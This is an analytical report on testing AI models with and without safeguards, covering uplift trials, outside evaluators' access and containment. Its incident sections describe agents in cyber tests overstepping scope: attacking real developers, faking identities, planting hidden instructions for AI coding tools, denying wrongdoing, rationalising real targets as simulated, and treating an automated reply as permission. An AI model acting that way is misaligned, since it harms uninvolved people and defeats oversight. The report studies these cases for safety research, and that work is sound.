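Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2, but objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have changed its mind. In the exercise for that model, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The increase in working days could suggest fast progress, while the low feasibility scores could suggest that the model is still far from dangerous. Without a threshold set in advance, outsiders can't tell how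 Anthropic would weigh these results.

Outsiders learn even less from a statement about a threshold if it comes without scores. In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This is an important warning about what the model can do, but a classification can't show how much of that ability the safeguards keep from users. Readers need scores from the same test with the safeguards on and off to measure this effect.

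### The case for publishing both results

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish safety test results from both before and after mitigations are applied. They reviewed companies' disclosures about their models up to early 2025. OpenAI did best, with detailed comparisons of o1 before and after mitigations. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but didn't state how often that version refused. It reported whether the models crossed certain thresholds but not how they performed with safeguards.

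Other companies disclosed less. Google reported dangerous-capability tests only for the released Gemini 1.5, although customers could fine-tune that model without restrictions on the data. Meta said in one sentence that it had found no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1 405B, but didn't say which version it had tested. In a cybersecurity study, Meta described some Llama models as "without guardrails", but they still refused requests. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation with its V3 model.

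These examples are old, and some companies have since changed their practice. Anthropic's 2026 cards, for example, state which version of the model was used in most tests. But their terminology is still a problem, since "no safeguards" can describe a model that refuses requests.

The argument for publishing both results is that each could change what a developer should do. Bowen and colleagues set out four combinations:

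| | Released model reliably refuses | Released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found without safeguards | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| Dangerous capability found without safeguards | May be safe through a restricted API; the developer must protect the weights and be cautious about offering fine-tuning | The developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release |

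A developer that tests only the helpful-only version of its model can't tell whether the safeguards work. If it tests only the released model and the model fails a dangerous task, the developer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards stopped it.

#### The chemistry test

To illustrate the point, the researchers estimated knowledge and compliance for four models from 2024. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the WMDP benchmark. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite those questions as open-ended requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send. They kept the 39 requests that a safety classifier rated unsafe and had another model judge the responses.

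| Model | Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions | Compliance with the open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 45% | 10–15% |

The o1 model looks as safe as the Claude and Gemini models when judged only by compliance, but as dangerous as GPT-4o when judged only by accuracy. A regulator that set the limit at 60% accuracy would want OpenAI to strengthen GPT-4o's refusals and protect o1's weights from theft. If the limit were 80%, the regulator could accept all four models, but GPT-4o's high compliance would still be a reason to worry about its successors.

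The compliance figures are imprecise because the test used only 39 requests. The 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 65% for GPT-4o and about 6% to 27% for a model that complied with five requests. The gap between GPT-4o and the others is therefore probably real, but the test is too small to rank the other three. The accuracy figures are more precise, with a margin of about five percentage points either way. GPT-4o also wrote the requests, and it may be more likely to comply with requests in its own wording.

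The accuracy figures come from released models, because companies normally keep pre-mitigation versions private. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice questions, and the researchers describe the scores as lower bounds on pre-mitigation ability. They suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even with open weights if the limit were 60%, but this is doubtful because a lower bound below 60% doesn't rule out a true ability above it.

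They checked the method by fine-tuning Llama 3 models to be helpful-only. Refusals fell sharply while accuracy stayed about the same, as in the Safety Gap Toolkit's tests. This result supports using harmless-looking questions to estimate a model's knowledge.

#### Objections and recommendations

Bowen and colleagues argue that a model's refusal rate matters even if its helpful-only version can't do anything dangerous, because the rate shows whether the developer's methods will work when a later model is dangerous. They are replying to the objection that a developer needs only one good argument that its model is safe. They concede that making a helpful-only version just for testing creates something thieves might want, but they think strict access controls can manage that risk.

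They recommend that companies report what a model can do without safeguards, how often it refuses requests with safeguards on, and how well the safeguards withstand attack. Companies could tell the public only whether a model crossed a threshold and give the exact scores and other details to a government body. They also want AI safety agencies to be able to run their own tests on the versions without safeguards.

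Voluntary safety frameworks may not be specific enough to ensure that developers test their models with and without safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, a company that adopted the best commitments from all 12 would score only 39%. The researchers found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. They assessed only what companies had written, so a company's actual testing could be better or worse than its score suggests.

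### Training a version for the dangerous task

A helpful-only model answers dangerous questions, but its developer may not have taught it to answer them well. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler argued that this makes helpful-only testing too weak. He wanted developers to also train versions specifically for dangerous tasks, such as designing a new biological weapon, and to test how capable that training could make them. Without such versions, he wrote, companies were underestimating the risks their models could pose.

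According to Adler, only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and public reports gave limited evidence that it had followed through. OpenAI's reason for such tests, given in its first *Preparedness Framework*, was that fine-tuning and other subject-specific enhancements may better elicit a model's capabilities. In a reply to Adler's post, someone who had worked on early dangerous-capability tests in 2022 recalled warning then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning, and being assured by colleagues that it would come eventually.

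Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolding and fine-tuning it for new purposes. Adler largely agreed, but pointed out that companies sometimes already have specialized versions in-house and don't seem to test them. A 2026 example makes his concern plausible. According to Mowshowitz, the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR examined was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

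OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss in 2025 came close to what Adler had asked for. It made the model more capable in biology but little different in cybersecurity, so the value of such training seems to depend on the subject. A stronger model might gain more from the same training, so one experiment isn't enough to tell how much developers miss by leaving it out of their tests.

Anthropic reports taking a less demanding approach in its biology tests of Mythos 5.1. Its red-teamers used a helpful-only snapshot with extended thinking, web search and research tools. These strong aids address some of the scaffolding problem, but they aren't the same as training the model on the dangerous task.

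Developers have some reason to hesitate before training a version to be as good as possible at weapons biology. It would be more dangerous than a helpful-only model if it were stolen, and the training data might be hazardous too. The case for taking these risks is strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights, since attackers could then do the training themselves. For a closed model, the case depends more on whether customers can fine-tune it and how likely thieves are to get the weights.

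### Trials with people

A high score on any of these tests shows what the model can do, but not whether a person would do better with the model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that developers should measure this uplift directly, and propose comparing three groups: people working with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-only group helps researchers detect when participants have merely passed on the model's answer.

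Their main measure is a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with the model. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small trial, however, a single lucky participant could trigger that warning.

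#### OpenAI's biology study, 2024

OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind and published it in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, it randomly assigned people to use the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Participants wrote answers to tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts graded the answers out of 10.

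The biologists given GPT-4 used a research-only version that would answer dangerous questions directly, while the students given GPT-4 used the ordinary version with its safeguards. Biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than biologists without it. Students with the model scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher, respectively, than students without it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

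The results don't show that experts benefit more from such models than students do, because the two groups used different versions and refusals may have limited what the students could get. The lack of statistical significance is also less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI adjusted for having made many comparisons. It acknowledged that the experts' gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested that alone.

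Such adjustments normally keep researchers from reporting chance results as real effects. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should worry more about missing a real effect, and they recommend publishing results with and without the adjustment. They also argue that researchers who claim a model is safe should show that any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance, because failing to find an effect isn't enough.

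#### Anthropic's acquisition-planning trial, 2025

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only basic internet resources. The other participants could also use one of the two models with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

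| Participants used | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4, safeguards removed | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4, safeguards removed | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

This is much stronger evidence of uplift than OpenAI had found. It contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections, because the company couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

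The ratio for Opus 4 is very uncertain. Using the ends of the published ranges, it could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12), though both scores are unlikely to be at opposite extremes. The score without the model also limits how high the ratio can go. If people score 25% without the model, a perfect score with it gives a ratio of only 4. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern, and this trial's control group scored too high for the trial to show an effect that large.

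Critics say the uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in general have too few participants, lack control groups and use inconsistent methods. Anthropic's trial also tested only planning, and a person can write a plan that earns a good grade without being able to carry it out.

#### The laboratory trial, 2026

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from a copy of its genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, and the investigators didn't know who was in which group.

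The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without them. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better. The ratio of the completion rates is 0.8, with an interval from about 0.2 to 2.8.

The trial's results therefore make very large uplift unlikely. If the models had made novices five times as likely to finish, about a third of the novices who used them would have finished. The results don't rule out a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people tried.

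Participants with language models did, however, have higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also probably got further on tasks they didn't finish. The researchers did the pooled analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

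The abstract doesn't specify which of the models' safeguards were off. If the models refused some requests or classifiers blocked some, the trial would understate the uplift from an unmitigated model. In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, participants used models with the safeguards removed.

### Why high scores may bring little uplift

A benchmark question contains the relevant information and has a known answer, but a novice in the laboratory whose cells have died has to notice what might have gone wrong, describe it accurately and judge whether the model's explanation makes sense. The model has no information about most of what happened unless the novice reports it.

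Expertise affected the last of these steps in Anthropic's red teaming of Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't carried them forward. Anthropic's STEM fellows, who have scientific training, also found they needed their own knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers. A model could therefore score high on a test in which an expert writes the prompt and checks the answer, yet help a novice very little.

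Long procedures reduce the benefit further. In a hypothetical procedure with three independent stages, a novice with a 40% chance of completing each one would finish about 6% of the time. If a model raised each chance to 45%, the novice would finish about 9% of the time. A trial with around 75 people in each group would probably miss that improvement. Real stages aren't independent, and one very difficult stage could stop nearly everyone, even if the model helped with the others.

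In all three trials, the control group could use the internet but not a model, so the trials measured only what the models added to internet access. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize red teaming for usually leaving out this comparison, because testers count a harmful answer as a success whether or not it would have helped anyone.

Capability tests may not overestimate uplift for experts. An expert can judge the model's answers, already has the practical skills, and may mainly want to save time or fill a gap in a neighboring field. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 described roughly that kind of help.

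### Why trials of older models don't settle the matter

Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. A newer model might give clearer instructions, interpret photographs of an experiment better or make fewer mistakes that a novice would miss. People have also had more practice using such models. Repeating the same laboratory tasks now could therefore give different results.

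Expert ratings suggest that models' recent progress in biology has been uneven. Red-teamers who had used both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model's uplift as equal or lower. In a later exercise, Mythos 5.2 saved more working time than Opus 5.5 did in a separate one, but failures of judgment continued. These studies mostly involved trained scientists, so they don't directly show how much the models would help novices.

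Large trials take months to plan, run and analyze, and developers release new models more often than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier trials to estimate how changes in benchmark scores translate into changes in uplift:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here each BM is a model's score on a public benchmark, and each β is that score's weight, estimated from past trials. A developer could then estimate uplift from a new model's scores and run another trial only if the estimate exceeded a set limit, with occasional checks in between.

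The method needs many comparable trials. The three described here measured graded answers, graded plans and finished laboratory work, and they differed in which safeguards were off. Researchers can't combine a ratio of 2.53 for written plans with one of 0.8 for completed experiments as if both measured the same thing. For the estimates to apply to unmitigated models, the benchmark scores would also have to come from models with the same safeguards off as the ones participants used.

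## Reports by outside evaluators who tested models with safeguards off

When a developer tests its own model, outsiders have to trust its choice of which version to test and its account of the results. Some developers have let other organizations run tests with some safeguards off. The published cases show that such access is possible, but they aren't a representative sample. Developers chose who got access, and one of the best-documented tests drew attention because the models attacked real targets.

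The most prominent outside evaluator is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with about 100 employees. It was the only government organization outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing in April 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Private evaluators include METR and Irregular, a security company that measures how well models hack.

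### What the evaluators received

AISI has switched off the developer's classifiers as standard practice in its cyber tests, which it can do as a trusted testing partner. AISI's *Incident Report* on its July 2026 tests explains that the classifiers would hide what the model can do. The refusal training remains in the weights, so AISI has mostly tested chat models with their outer safeguards off. The table below contains no clear case of an outside evaluator testing a helpful-only model.

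Given that practice, the classifiers were probably also off when AISI produced the scores reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But CAISI must have tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, with its protections on, because OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a search for ways past them. The figures for Irregular come from its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. A dash marks a detail missing from these accounts.

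| Evaluator | Model | Date | Version received | Channel and time | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | June to early July 2025 | Public models, some outer filters relaxed | OpenAI's public API, for several weeks | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with harmful requests |
| CAISI | ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Early access, then the released system with its protections on | — | Two security flaws; an attack combining them with other methods worked about half the time |
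| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Classifiers probably off | Findings published six days after the model's announcement | 68.6% on expert-level cyber tasks |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Classifiers probably off | — | 71.4% on the same tasks; finished a 32-step simulated intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts |
| AISI | Seven models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | July 25–28, 2026 | Classifiers off | Agents ran in AISI's research environment for up to four days | 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs |
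| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Reported September 2026 | Pre-release, cyber classifiers off | — | Unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | — | — | Solved 63% of easy hacking challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| METR | Claude models involved in earlier incidents | 2026 | Transcripts and interviews with staff | Eight weeks, with an option to extend | Investigation agreed |
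| AISI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Reported December 2026 | Safeguards off | Median of 42.6 and 15.4 hours per successful run | Took control of a hardened simulated network in every completed run |

Classifiers normally run alongside the model on the developer's servers. So when AISI tests a closed model with the classifiers off, the weights probably stay with the developer, while AISI's own machines run the agent's tools. The incident report describes those machines in some detail but not how they connect to the models.

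Outside evaluators need the developer's consent to get access, and governments can interfere. In September 2026, AISI disclosed that no organization outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites press reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. A British minister later said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name all the models.

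### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. These tests measure a model's inclinations more than its skill, for example whether it will help with an obvious crime. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exchange, and OpenAI published its half the same day.

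Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models by API, and each relaxed some external filters that would have interrupted the tests. Anthropic examined four OpenAI models, all since superseded, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

A helpful-only version of Opus 4 played the user, presumably because the ordinary version might have refused to write some of the requests. It started from 250 prompts, invented scenarios, and held long conversations with the model under test. Another copy of Opus 4 then graded the transcripts without being told which model had produced them. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

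GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with requests about illegal drugs, weapons and terrorist attacks when their system prompt encouraged it. A direct request was usually enough, though some requests took several attempts or a flimsy excuse, such as a claim to be doing research. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. o3 was sometimes too cautious, in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

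Because the filters were relaxed, these results mainly reflect how each model was trained. They don't show what a ChatGPT user could have obtained, since the product can have extra instructions and filters that the API lacks. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards they didn't test might have blocked many of the harmful requests.

The scores are also a poor basis for ranking the two companies. One Claude model wrote the scenarios and another graded them, and Anthropic knew its own models better. Bowman and colleagues describe the choice of starting prompts as fairly arbitrary and warn that the absolute scores aren't meaningful. The form of access also limited what Anthropic could test. It left out o3-pro, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, because the model didn't work with the API that Anthropic's tools best supported. It also had to skip tests that require reading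 a model's private reasoning.

These conversations took place in invented settings, so a model that agreed to do something harmful could not carry it out. In its cyber tests a year later, AISI gave agents an internet connection.

### Agents that attacked real targets during a test

In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network that an agent tries to break into, with an existing one. The agent's goal was to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5 and 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off the classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

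On July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the test's scope, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol.

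One Mythos 5 agent took the most serious actions. It invented people to vouch for its code, sent deceptive messages and files to real developers, and left hidden instructions for AI coding tools. When another user publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental matches in its searches. In a separate run, an agent left account details and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

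The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm to anyone. But it says that in several cases the attempt failed only because a person was alert.

Both of Sol's actions occurred in one run. If each run used only one model, agents went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of 35 with Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. These rates are only a rough guide, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

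#### What the missing classifiers explain

The agents might not have got as far with cyber classifiers on, since developers build these to block hacking. They also didn't have to break out of anything to get online, because AISI had given them internet access. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the choices to turn off the classifiers and allow internet access.

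Neither choice explains why an agent tried to deceive strangers to solve a puzzle about a simulated network. AISI attributes this mainly to the agent's persistence in looking for a way to finish a hard task. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. The misconfigured prompt can't be the full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

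AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) or to limit their internet use. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the simulated networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. The agents therefore had some information about what was in scope, but no instruction explicitly banned what they did.

According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, AISI stated in its technical report that Mythos 5's internal guardrails sometimes kept it from hacking more extensively. This is consistent with the model having lost its outer filters but kept its safety training.

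#### Replaying the attack

On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published follow-up studies of the incident. Anthropic restarted the task from one point in the original transcript and let different models continue. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. If the other models also ran without outer safeguards, the difference must come largely from the models themselves.

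The 83% applies only to an agent that has already reached that point. Among ordinary Mythos 5 runs, 21% went out of bounds, and most of those involved less serious actions.

AISI also tested whether the model had mistaken real people for characters in a simulation. It gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The edits didn't reduce the rate of attacks. When researchers asked whether continuing would cause harm, the model often said it would and then continued.

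In its written reasoning, the model often concluded that real targets were simulated, but it never made the opposite mistake. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favored conclusions that let it continue the task. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic's reply that its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately. That reply is about monitoring and doesn't change what the replays suggest about the model's inclinations.

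### Incidents in other testers' environments

On the day AISI disclosed the incident, a second independent organization reported that models had also tried to compromise outside systems during its tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained access to three organizations' systems during cyber tests in a partner's environment. Anthropic says the models ran without the cyber safeguards it ships with its released models, and that this is standard for such evaluations. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

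That mistake makes the conduct harder to interpret, because a model that attacks a real system after testers have told it that everything is simulated may be following instructions as it understands them. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 persisted after the summary identified the target as a real person, which is stronger evidence of a problem in the model.

In both incidents, the testers had removed the filters to measure ability, and the model could reach outsiders who had never agreed to take part. An unmitigated agent that can act on the internet may therefore do damage during the test itself, even if nobody steals or misuses it. The earlier argument for worst-case testing leaves out this risk. People usually worry instead that someone might steal the version made for the test.

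### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated supply chain

AISI also studied supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that other people rely on. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, in a full simulation where nothing an agent did could reach a live system. AISI published the results on September 28, 2026, as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*.

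Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. As in the July incident, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, and it used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified problems.

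AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so ambiguous instructions can't explain all of its behavior.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, so the 29.2% figure partly reflects how AISI set up the reply.

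#### How to read the 29.2%

OpenAI designs its standard safeguards to block this kind of activity, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the released product would complete such an attack. Estimating that would require comparable runs with the classifiers on.

AISI's task didn't call for these attacks, but Astra carried them out anyway, and the absence of a filter doesn't explain why. If AISI tested all three models in the same way, the classifiers also can't explain why Astra behaved differently from the two older models.

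Skill might explain part of that difference. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but it may have attempted some and failed. However, AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general at a higher rate than its predecessors, which suggests that skill doesn't explain the whole difference.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would in the real world. Astra might have attacked more freely because it suspected nobody would be hurt, or held back because it suspected a test. After comparing the transcripts with earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that it was possible the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

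OpenAI's own tests seem at first to contradict these results. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitors flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That is fewer than two flags per 1,000 tasks for either model.

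Both findings could be correct, because a model can behave better than its predecessor on everyday work and worse on hard security problems. Most of OpenAI's tasks presumably gave the model no reason to attack anyone, while AISI put it in a situation where an attack was a tempting way to succeed. The AISI result is more relevant to people who plan to run Astra on hard security problems without classifiers, and the OpenAI result is more relevant to a company using it for ordinary programming.

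### How testers and developers changed their containment

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. It acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. AISI had some warning, having reported on July 21 that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, the institute announced that it could resume most of its testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had supported the work. AISI had made three changes that it promised in its incident report:

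- Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and finer network controls limit what the agent can reach.
- Monitoring built for the purpose follows each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions that are out of scope. In July, the alert had come from general security monitoring, three days after the first unsanctioned action.
- Evaluation designers now assume that a capable model may go beyond its task. They limit the possible damage in advance and check that the intended solution works.

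AISI also began searching old tests for similar behavior and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time it disclosed the incident. It planned an independent review with METR. Anthropic signed its own agreement with METR for an investigation of the Claude incidents. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. METR can therefore learn things about the testing process that it couldn't learn by querying the models.

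OpenAI tightened controls on its internal use of Astra and similar models. It lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model), and monitoring of everything an agent does, including its chain of thought. A new model must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. OpenAI says a model with Astra's hacking ability needs safeguards against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorized actions, starting during development.

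AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. The Australian government has also issued guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

Tighter containment makes the tests less realistic. A real attacker has internet access, but a test agent that can't download a tool may fail at a task it could otherwise do, and the test would then underestimate what users could do with the model. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic by controlling connections more precisely, but a network that blocks every unexpected action will also block some legitimate ones.

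### A later test with the internet off

AISI got striking results from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra even in a closed environment. In December 2026, it reported on testing them in Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agent started without login credentials for the network and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

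GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran every attempt with the internet off.

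In this test, AISI asked the models to attack, so the results concern ability. Switching off the safeguards kept classifiers from blocking the work.

Other features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error in the network's router let the models reach internal systems from the start. The July tests had misconfigured prompts, and the Claude incidents involved a misconfigured network, so set-up errors seem to recur in this kind of work.

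The scores may be too low. AISI notes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all raise them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Earlier in 2026, AISI's red team got past similar safeguards, taking about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Getting advice is much easier than keeping an agent working on an attack for 15 hours without a classifier stopping it, so the red team's success doesn't show that an outsider could have repeated the Zero Energy result.

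## Which tests can be run through an API and which need the weights

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers, probably while the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. Evaluators could run many other tests of unmitigated models this way. Every test runs on a machine that holds the weights, but an evaluator without a copy can send instructions to the developer's machine and get the results back. Whether an API is enough depends on which instructions the developer accepts and how much the results reveal about the model.

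Ordinary customers usually reach only a chat model behind classifiers, so most of these tests need a special API for evaluators. Such an API could offer the following:

| Test or tool | What it adds | Can a server offer it without releasing the weights? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling a base model | Shows what the model learned in pretraining | Yes | Answers from a model with no refusal training |
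| Sampling a helpful-only model | Measures ability with few or no refusals | Yes | Dangerous answers, to anyone who gets into the account |
| Switching classifiers off | Separates the effect of the filters from that of refusal training | Yes | Answers that the filters would have blocked |
| Reading raw reasoning | Helps distinguish refusing or holding back from inability | Yes | Hazardous details, and text that could help train a rival model |
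| Token probabilities | Measures rare answers with far fewer samples | Yes | The model's internal width and possibly part of its last layer |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Removes refusals and brings out latent capabilities | Yes, if the developer doesn't filter the training data | Ways to undo the safeguards; the evaluator's data, to the developer |
| Custom training objectives | Control what the training changes and what it preserves | Yes in principle, but the server must run the evaluator's formula or code safely | The same as fine-tuning, and some details of the design |
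| Activations and gradients | Allow stronger attacks and a search for knowledge the model doesn't express | Partly; returning results is safer than returning raw values | The model's design and possibly some of its weights |
| Unrestricted changes to a private copy | Lets the evaluator try anything an attacker with the weights could | No | The whole model |

### The tests one by one

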